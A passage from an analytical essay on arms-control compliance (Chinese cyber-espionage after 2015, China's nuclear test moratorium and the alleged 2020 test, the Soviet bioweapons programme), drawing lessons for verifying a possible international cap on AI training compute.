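The most detailed early evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 groups of hackers that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 were into American networks. More than 70 were under way in April 2014, but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). (FireEye seems to have counted a break-in for every month it stayed active, which is how one month could contain more than a quarter of the total.)

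FireEye mainly saw its own customers' networks, and companies often discover a break-in months after it starts, so the figures for early 2016 are probably too low. But late discovery can't explain a decline that began two years earlier. Other observers also thought the fall was real. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers believed China appeared to be keeping its promise.

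Some hackers had only changed targets. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) that a group known for attacking American energy companies had apparently moved on to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. FireEye described another group that stopped breaking into American organisations but used servers in the United States to attack victims in Taiwan, India and Japan.

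Break-ins at American companies also continued on a smaller scale. In the eight months after the promise, FireEye found Chinese groups inside the networks of an aerospace company, a healthcare organisation and several technology firms. In some cases it saw no theft. In one case, hackers gathered files on navigation software, apparently to steal them. Either China's army or a Chinese competitor could use such software, and FireEye couldn't tell which one the hackers meant to help without knowing who received the files. Even a well-documented intrusion, therefore, might not count as a violation.

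### Why the fall began before the agreement

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents announced the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. FireEye attributes the change to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from the American government. *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed.

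The dates fit some of these causes better than others. Xi was already promoting the anti-corruption drive in January 2013. It gave officers a reason to stop using army resources for private work, but break-ins did not begin to fall steadily until more than a year later. Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security in February 2014, closer to when the fall began. The largest change to the army's hacking units came on 31 December 2015, when Xi moved them into a new Strategic Support Force. That was too late to cause a fall in 2014, though officers may have become more cautious if they expected the move.

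Exposure alone also seems to have been too weak to cause the decline. In February 2013 a report that FireEye calls its own named an army unit, 61398, as the source of years of theft. China denied it, and break-ins did not begin to fall for more than a year. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers, its first charges against foreign officials for commercial hacking, and the decline began soon afterwards. The indictments are the closest match in time, but timing alone is weak evidence that they caused the decline.

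The agreement probably helped a little. FireEye saw a further drop in hacking just before Xi's visit, which China may have arranged to avoid embarrassment, and the threat of sanctions gave Beijing a reason to stay cautious. But I don't think the evidence supports giving any single cause most of the credit. Xi already wanted firmer control over China's hackers, and American pressure had made commercial theft riskier, so by September 2015 keeping the promise required little change. Leeds, discussed earlier, expected governments to make mostly promises they intend to keep. A compute cap that China signed while it was already short of chips might look just as successful for its first year or two.

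### How the promise lost force

American officials later concluded that China had resumed commercial theft. In November 2017 the Justice Department announced charges against three men linked to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. Prosecutors said the men had hacked three companies and taken trade secrets about satellite navigation from one of them, Trimble, within months of the 2015 promise. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft.

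The American government went further in 2018. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of technology companies, as well as firms that manage other companies' networks. It said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The deputy attorney general said the hacking broke the 2015 promise.

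China denied these accusations, and the accused in both cases remained out of reach of American courts, so no trial has tested the evidence. If the December charges are right, China secretly broke the promise, which it had never renounced. The Boyusec case could have been a lapse in enforcement.

The promise also lost much of what had supported it. The two governments reaffirmed it in October 2017, but their regular high-level talks then lapsed. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly in response to technology theft, and it was also tightening restrictions on Chinese technology companies. China could hope in 2015 to avoid economic punishment by restraining its hackers, but by late 2018 it was being punished for so many other things that restraint would probably have brought little relief.

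This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The alleged theft from Trimble took place before relations had deteriorated so far. The early lull may also have been partly a side effect of reorganisation, as civilian intelligence officers and their contractors took over the army's work. In that case, hacking would have increased again even if the two governments had stayed on good terms.

### Talks suspended over Taiwan

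In August 2022 China openly closed several channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. On 5 August China's foreign ministry listed eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on illegal migration, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change. Legal assistance would normally include the help with cybercrime investigations that both governments had promised in 2015.

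Two of these channels rested on written agreements, one from 1998 on military safety at sea and one from 2000 on legal assistance. China stopped cooperating without withdrawing from either agreement, so both still existed but were of little use.

| Channel | Stopped | Restarted | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | August 2022 | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Cooperation against drugs | August 2022 | November 2023 | 15 months |
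| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Talks on military safety at sea | August 2022 | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Calls between regional commanders | August 2022 | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Nuclear arms control talks | July 2024 | Informal contacts in 2026 | At least 18 months |

Climate talks resumed first, after Xi and President Joe Biden met in Bali, CNN (2022) reported. Military channels took longer to reopen. Relations had begun to improve, but they soured again when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, according to Axios' *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications* (2023). The Pentagon said China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary on the day of the shootdown.

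Xi and Biden agreed in November 2023 to restore the military channels and cooperation against drugs, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The regional commanders did not speak until almost ten months later, in a call that Bloomberg (2024) described as their first conversation since the suspension.

Nuclear talks followed a similar course. American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, but on 17 July 2024 China announced that it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages, worth a little over $1 billion in total, that Washington had announced since December 2023. The State Department replied that linking the talks to the arms sales made an arms race more likely.

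The arms sales may not have been the only reason. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points out that China's spokesperson mentioned other American behaviour too, and that the November meeting had disappointed both sides. The Americans had wanted to learn more about China's nuclear forces and complained that they had heard nothing new. The Chinese saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. If Kulacki is right, China already thought the talks were worth little, and the arms sales to Taiwan were the occasion for suspending them.

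By December 2026 the two governments had not held another formal meeting on nuclear arms control. They talked quietly that year about American claims that China had tested a nuclear device. On 19 November China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

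### Cooperation as leverage

A government uses cooperation as leverage when it withholds help in one field to punish or influence another government's conduct in a different one. This works best when the other side values the cooperation more. The Diplomat (2022) noted that China had cancelled work on issues that were priorities for the United States. The cancelled work did not include trade, where a halt would have hurt China badly.

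The more urgently American officials say they need a channel for AI incidents, the more China could gain by threatening to close it. Chinese leaders would have more to lose from closing it if they came to fear the same accidents and believed that the channel was useful to them.

The people who run a safety channel may have no control over the dispute that closes it. Climate negotiators had no say in Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, and Biden could not order the Speaker of the House to cancel it. An AI agreement with China would be vulnerable to decisions by American legislators, arms exporters and ship captains, as well as by Xi. China's form of government makes its response faster, since the leadership can stop eight kinds of cooperation at once without asking a legislature.

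Democracies use this leverage too. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The invasion was a far graver reason than a politician's visit, but the war had increased the nuclear risks that the talks addressed.

A government can suspend a channel without changing its conduct. China stopped discussing climate change with the United States in 2022 but kept its own climate policies. It could likewise keep to a compute cap while refusing to answer questions about it. The US–China AI dialogue announced in 2026 could close in the same way. If it stayed closed for 25 months, as the commanders' line did, that would be more than three times the seven-month lead that Finke estimates American models have.

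## China's halt to nuclear tests since 1996

On 29 July 1996, China exploded a nuclear device and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. It has publicly stood by this moratorium under Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping, despite its quarrels with the United States. In 2026, however, the United States accused China of having secretly broken it in 2020.

### From 45 tests to none

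China carried out its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964. Its 45th was in July 1996, at the Lop Nur site in Xinjiang, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The United States carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

In October 1993 China promised to help conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996. It then hurried to finish its own tests. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, count six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice China's average pace. China held out for the right to conduct "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which could have let it keep testing under the treaty. It gave up that demand in June 1996, two days before its 44th test, according to the Los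 Angeles Times' *China Detonates Nuclear Blast but Vows to Join Ban*. China said it would test once more and then stop, and it did. A government that accepted a compute cap starting at a later date might rush to finish its largest training runs first.

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine of them have not. Newsday lists China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel as having signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

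China has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Beyond that, China's moratorium is a public statement, the kind of promise a government can usually break with the fewest consequences. China had a convenient excuse to end the moratorium in 1999, when the US Senate rejected the treaty. Instead it contrasted its own commitment with America's conduct, as Pacific Forum's *CTBT Rejection* observed at the time.

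### Why China agreed to stop

Many of China's weapons scientists and military officers wanted to keep testing. They argued that China was "not technically ready" to stop, Gill and Medeiros report. The other nuclear powers had learned more from their tests, and the United States was spending heavily on ways to check its warheads without exploding them. American missile defences might also one day stop most of China's small arsenal. The foreign ministry wanted to sign the test ban treaty, and the leadership sided with it.

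One explanation is that China's weapons scientists had already learned most of what they needed. In 1999, the Chinese government denied an American accusation that it had stolen warhead designs, and said its scientists had worked out in the 1970s and 1980s how to build neutron bombs and smaller warheads. Gill and Medeiros think such progress may have made it easier to sign the test ban treaty. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 commentary in The Japan Times, supposed that China signed because it expected a technical breakthrough to replace testing.

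In *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997), Xiangli Sun, a physicist in China's weapons complex, compared the nuclear powers' programmes and concluded that the ban would constrain China's more than the others'. That is probably right, though someone in Sun's position had reason to stress the sacrifice. But China's existing warheads worked, and the treaty did not limit how many more it could build. China has since expanded its arsenal rapidly without openly resuming tests.

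Gill and Medeiros put more weight on the diplomatic harm of staying outside the treaty. After France finished testing in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grants to China after a test in May 1995, and some analysts believe China cancelled another test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about pollution from Lop Nur. China had also called for nuclear disarmament for decades, so opposing a treaty that most developing countries wanted would have looked hypocritical. In its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), Beijing described the moratorium partly as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

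Stopping the tests also brought China benefits. Japan began negotiating a package of loans worth about $5.3 billion late in 1996 and restored its grants in 1997. Zou Yunhua adds in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that China wanted a peaceful environment in which to develop its economy.

Gill and Medeiros also describe a growing community of Chinese arms control experts. Zou, an army officer who served in the Chinese delegation, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was inevitable. Sha Zukang, the ambassador to the negotiations, took the foreign ministry's case to military leaders. But the ministry did not set up its arms control department until 1997, and Gill and Medeiros think the leadership had probably decided in principle by 1993 to sign. The experts may therefore have done more to shape the terms and defend the policy afterwards than to bring it about.

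Diplomatic pressure best explains why China stopped testing in 1996, since its scientists still wanted more tests. But the pressure might have failed if China had lacked a reliable warhead. Gill and Medeiros found little sign that China's leaders had come to value arms control for its own sake. The leaders defended the decision as good for China.

### How the monitoring network detects explosions

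The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs an international network to detect nuclear explosions. By February 2026, the organisation had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material.

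Seismic stations matter most for underground tests. Vibrations reach each station at a different time, which lets analysts calculate where they began. Analysts then compare two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves that move the ground from side to side. A chemical explosion can look much like a small nuclear one, so the best confirmation is radioactive gas. However, an underground test may not release enough gas to detect.

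The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

| Explosion | Estimated yield, tonnes of TNT | Compared with 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| China's 44th test, 8 June 1996 | 20,000–80,000 | 40–160 times |
| China's 45th test, 29 July 1996 | 1,000–5,000 | 2–10 times |
| Alleged test, 22 June 2020 | 10 | One-fiftieth |

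Whether an explosion below 500 tonnes can be detected depends on where it happens. At an old test site, analysts can compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier explosions. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin suggested that this comparison could reveal explosions of a few tonnes.

A government can also muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a salt cavity once reduced an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40. At a factor of 20, a 10,000-tonne explosion would look like one of 500 tonnes, but the cavity would have to be enormous, and the testers could not be sure beforehand how well the muffling would work.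 Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock.

### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling, a technique that muffles the seismic signal of an explosion. He also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. The United States had reported concerns about activity at Lop Nur since 2019, but had never directly accused China of violating the test ban.

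Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which he considered almost certainly a single explosion. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that American officials put its yield at 10 tonnes.

The numbers are at least consistent, assuming the event was an explosion. China's last acknowledged test had a magnitude of 4.3, and an underground explosion's yield falls roughly twentyfold for each whole unit of magnitude. An explosion of magnitude 2.75 would therefore be about a hundred times smaller than that test, or 10 to 50 tonnes. If 10 tonnes was only the apparent yield, decoupling in rock could have concealed a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes.

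The CTBTO could not confirm a nuclear test. On the day of DiNanno's speech, the organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with one. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak to identify their cause from the network's data alone. The coordinates it gave for them are about 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, though locations based on such faint signals can be far off.

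NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found a pattern of waves that an explosion could have produced. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and small earthquakes can produce the same pattern. Ben Dando, who leads this work at NORSAR, told NPR that there was no strong, conclusive evidence (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels, taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or left no visible signs.

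China's foreign ministry called the accusation "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests, NPR (2026) reported. The American government did have a motive. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Global Issues' *Resumption of Nuclear-Explosive Testing* (2025). In August 2026 Yeaw cited the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparing to resume American ones, Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*.

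The accusation may be true despite the motive for making it, and American intelligence agencies may have better evidence than they have published. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, points out that the intelligence assessments date from the Biden administration, but also suggests that analysts could have mistaken a conventional explosion, or a permitted experiment with no chain reaction, for a nuclear test. On the public evidence, a small Chinese test is possible but unproven. If it happened, it was a secret breach with some military value, because the National Academies report found that even tests below 100 tonnes can help scientists check a warhead's safety or develop simple low-yield weapons.

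Inspectors might have settled the matter in 2020, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection. China wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026). China also objected to inspections based on other countries' national technical means, since the United States and Russia had far better ones than it did.

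The two governments have discussed the allegation privately, but they disagree even about what they discussed. In October 2026 CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, which Chinese officials then denied. An AI treaty that postponed inspections until every important country had ratified it could likewise leave its parties arguing for years over weak evidence.

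### Why a cap on AI training would be harder to keep

Whatever happened in 2020, China has very probably carried out no tests like its large ones of the 1990s. Its restraint has outlasted two changes of leader, the Senate's rejection of the treaty, and tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea. An authoritarian government can evidently keep a promise for decades when doing so requires little sacrifice and brings status, and when foreigners can detect a serious violation. It also helped that China's main rivals had stopped testing. *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily, marked the moratorium's 30th anniversary by praising China's "stability, continuity, and predictability".

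China would probably give up more under a cap on AI training than it did under the test ban, which left it with working warheads and the freedom to build more. Under a cap, Chinese companies could keep selling their existing models and improve them with better methods, but they couldn't use larger training runs to catch up with American companies. The sacrifice would also grow over time, as cheaper chips made the forbidden runs easier to afford.

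Diplomatic incentives also currently favor training larger AI models, whereas in 1996 they favored ending nuclear tests. By early 1996 every other nuclear power had stopped testing, so China stood out by continuing. No leading AI country has stopped training larger models, and a country that releases a strong one wins admiration, as China did with DeepSeek's R1. This could change if the United States accepted a cap first and other countries followed, leaving China as the last holdout, as it was in 1996.

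Finally, foreigners would be less likely to notice a violation of an AI commitment. They can detect a large nuclear explosion from abroad, as they detected CFC-11 emissions, but AI training leaves no comparable trace. Any confirmed nuclear explosion would also violate the ban, whereas inspectors who found a training run would still have to measure its size to tell whether it broke the limit. Even with a worldwide network built to detect nuclear tests, the United States took more than five years to publicly accuse China of an alleged small test.

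## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned it

Unlike the nuclear test ban, which had a network of sensors, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no monitoring. The Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect in 1975 until the country's collapse in 1991. This is the largest known secret breach of an arms control treaty.

Parties to the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. They may still work on vaccines and other defences. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspections, and their negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". The convention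 still has no inspectors, and in December 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that it provides no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times (2026) reported.

### The decision to cheat

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended America's work on offensive biological weapons. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to expand theirs. The official documents are still secret, but *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs much of the history from interviews with former weapons scientists.

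The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, but by the late 1960s some Defence Ministry officials thought the country's large nuclear arsenal made it useless. Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov helped to save it. Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics. According to a possibly invented story, he said the party would refuse to pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted a bigger one.

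Supporters of the biological weapons programme won the argument sometime between 1969 and 1971. In a top-secret edict of 1971, the leadership ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to the Defence Ministry. The Soviet Union had therefore already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed it in April 1972.

The Soviet Union gave up little by signing, because nobody would check whether it complied, and signing suited Leonid Brezhnev's foreign policy. Zilinskas quotes Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get Western credit and technology, while continuing large military programmes.

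Brezhnev led a single-party regime with a fairly collective leadership, the kind of authoritarian government that Weeks expects to make credible promises. But a leader's colleagues can only punish a broken promise if they know about it and object. Few Soviet officials knew about the biological weapons programme, and the Politburo left most military questions to the generals.

### Why the secret held

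Biopreparat had about forty research and production sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At its peak, the whole programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories and institutes, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) counts about fifty centres that worked wholly or partly for the programme. Such estimates will vary because many sites also did legal work.

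That legal work was also the best cover for the weapons programme. The Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so new laboratories and fermentation plants did not look suspicious. Biopreparat's staff split their work about equally between weapons and cures. In 1974 the leadership issued another edict, this one promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. It must have made it easier to explain why the country was hiring so many biologists.

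The leadership also divided the work so that few people understood all of it. Zilinskas reports that the programme was more highly classified than even the nuclear one, because it was illegal under international law. Officials needed a special clearance, known as F, and even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. Between 1990 and 1993, other researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, in which the word "biological" does not appear. Some of the planners may have known about the programme and kept quiet, but many had probably never heard of it. Military scientists did, however, sometimes tell civilian colleagues more than they should have.

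The KGB also told many of the people involved that the Americans were cheating. Every former scientist from the secret laboratories whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had been required to attend briefings on this. Some found the briefings crude, but they had little other information. Senior intelligence officials probably knew that the United States had ended its programme, so the belief was partly an invention of the Soviet state to keep its own people loyal.

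American openness did little to change it. In August 1972 Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet advocates of the programme could claim that the Americans had simply moved the work into companies and universities, which was close to what the Soviet Union was doing.

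An AI treaty could face the same problem. If Chinese intelligence told Xi that an American company was secretly training a forbidden model, he would give American denials little weight and might approve a secret Chinese project in response.

Democracies have also kept relevant work secret. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American research into defences against germ weapons was pushing the treaty's limits. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States had left this research out of its annual declarations to the other parties. The research was far smaller than the Soviet programme and officially defensive, and journalists could expose it without having to flee the country.

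### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the defectors

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Workers at a military plant had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and run the machines for several hours without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses put the deaths at about 105.

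Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. People occasionally catch anthrax from meat, so foreign governments could not simply dismiss the explanation. Examining patients or visiting the plant might have let them disprove it, but the treaty gave them no right to do either.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later visits to Soviet and Russian sites, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the outbreak made Western governments suspicious but led to no concerted response. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had collected a good deal of worrying intelligence, but their leaders paid attention only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. Pasechnik had been a research director at a Biopreparat institute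 in Leningrad. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew more about how its parts fitted together.

Pasechnik defected 14 years after the treaty took effect and ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

### The visits of the 1990s

President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with what Pasechnik had told them. In 1990 Gorbachev invited their experts to visit Biopreparat. But the governments spent so long negotiating the details, such as which sites the experts would see and for how long, that the institutes had time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

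The experts visited four institutes in January 1991. At one, officials closed parts of the main building, claiming those areas were under quarantine. At another, technical staff admitted to a dangerous line of research, but senior officials then contradicted them. Alibekov, who had taken part on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. The Soviet government insisted on return visits. Its team toured four American sites in December 1991, saw the remains of the programme that Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States had kept it in reserve.

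In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and ordered the programme to stop. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit their non-military biological sites on about 24 hours' notice. A Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's old institute with American and British observers present. Kelly recalls that the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

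American and British teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, one of which they had already seen in 1991. At the three new sites, they found signs of past weapons work, including reinforced buildings and safety precautions stricter than the current work required. But Russia used a legal definition of each site, which kept the teams from fully exploring suspicious facilities next door. The teams never got into the military laboratories, which were the most important sites.

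There were also obstacles on the American and British side. When Russian inspectors asked to visit two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, the company agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. The industry's anger contributed to America's decision in 2001 to reject a proposed inspection system for the convention. The American and British governments also had many other things to discuss with Russia and gradually paid less attention to this issue. In April 1996 Russia's foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the visits and never got a reply.

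According to Zilinskas, the Defence Ministry undermined Yeltsin's order from the start by keeping its institutes open and their work secret. If the institutes kept developing weapons against the president's wishes, that was a failure to enforce his order rather than a secret breach of the treaty by the government, but outsiders could not tell which it was. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive. In October 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about alleged biological weapons work by Ukraine and the United States (Arms Control Law, *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, 2022).

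Foreign inspectors did not get into the most important sites even after a president had admitted to the programme. The parties to an AI treaty would do better to agree on access to military data centres before any of them is accused of cheating. American AI companies would then have to accept Chinese inspectors, and would probably dislike this even more than Pfizer did.

### How a secret AI project would compare

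**Dual use.** Forbidden work would be harder to detect in AI than in biology. Some Soviet laboratories had buildings and equipment that made little sense for their official purpose, and inspectors could still see them years later. A data centre can use the same chips to serve customers one month and train a forbidden model the next, and its operators could then delete the files. An inspector who arrived a year later might find nothing unusual unless someone had been monitoring the chips all along.

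However, advanced AI chips are easier to track than microbes, because microbes reproduce and the chips come from a few manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret project with a thousand chips would need only 0.1% of that million.

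A forbidden AI project could fit in one building, whereas the Soviet programme needed dozens of sites. The table uses the earlier estimate of chip speed and takes its descriptions of what each site would look like from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
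| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips if nobody has tried to hide it. In one test, software for spotting data centres in satellite images detected every site above roughly that size and missed all four smaller ones. A government could therefore break the draft treaty's limit at a site that satellites would probably miss, though a run a hundred times larger would need a more visible site or several years. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried hard enough.

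Research into better training methods would be even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more computing power to find out which ones were useful.

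A secret AI project would have a large advantage over the Soviet programme because fewer people would need to know about it. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, and one project would need only some of them. It may need even fewer as AI systems take over more of the research.

The Soviet case allows a very rough estimate of the chance that someone would defect from a secret AI project. If 25,000 people worked in the Soviet programme throughout the 14 years before Pasechnik defected, the programme had one defector in 350,000 person-years of work. A secret AI project with 300 staff would involve 900 person-years of work over three years. At the Soviet rate, its chance of producing a defector would be about 0.3%.

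But most Soviet staff knew too little to reveal much. If only one in a hundred knew enough, the rate among them was one defection per 3,500 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 300 well-informed staff would have about a 23% chance of producing a defector in three years. A single defection is far too little evidence to establish a reliable rate, but on either assumption the project would probably stay secret for three years.

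Leading AI researchers are easier to watch than tens of thousands of biologists and technicians. Many publish their work and know colleagues abroad, who might notice if several researchers suddenly went quiet. Foreign intelligence agencies could keep a list of the most important ones and watch for the same sign. But a researcher might also stop publishing to protect an employer's trade secrets.

**Defectors and whistleblowers.** An insider would probably be even more valuable in an AI case, because less would be visible from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that employees who are unaware of a violation may still know facts that contradict their government's declarations. An electrician, for example, might know that a building holds twice as many chips as the government reported. Soviet technical staff also revealed some information during the 1991 visits,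 before senior officials contradicted them.

Getting such people to talk would be difficult. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers, but some of DeepSeek's staff have reportedly had to give up their passports. An insider who escaped would also need convincing evidence. Pasechnik's account became more believable when inspectors visited the places he had described, but inspectors following up a tip about AI might find only ordinary servers with the relevant files deleted. Copies of training records would help, although the accused government would probably call them forgeries.

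The information would also have to come much sooner than it did from the Soviet Union. Even a whistleblower who came forward within a year might describe a model that the government was already using.

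## How inspections ended in North Korea, Iran and Russia

The Soviet Union could hide its weapons laboratories because the Biological Weapons Convention gave foreigners no right to inspect them. North Korea, Iran and Russia admitted inspectors under nuclear agreements but later shut most or all of them out. Their behaviour gives some idea of how an authoritarian government might end inspections under an AI treaty, how much warning the other parties would get, and what they could still find out afterwards.

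### North Korea's exit in 2002 and 2003

In December 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. It did not accept full inspections until April 1992, according to the *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its past plutonium production. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

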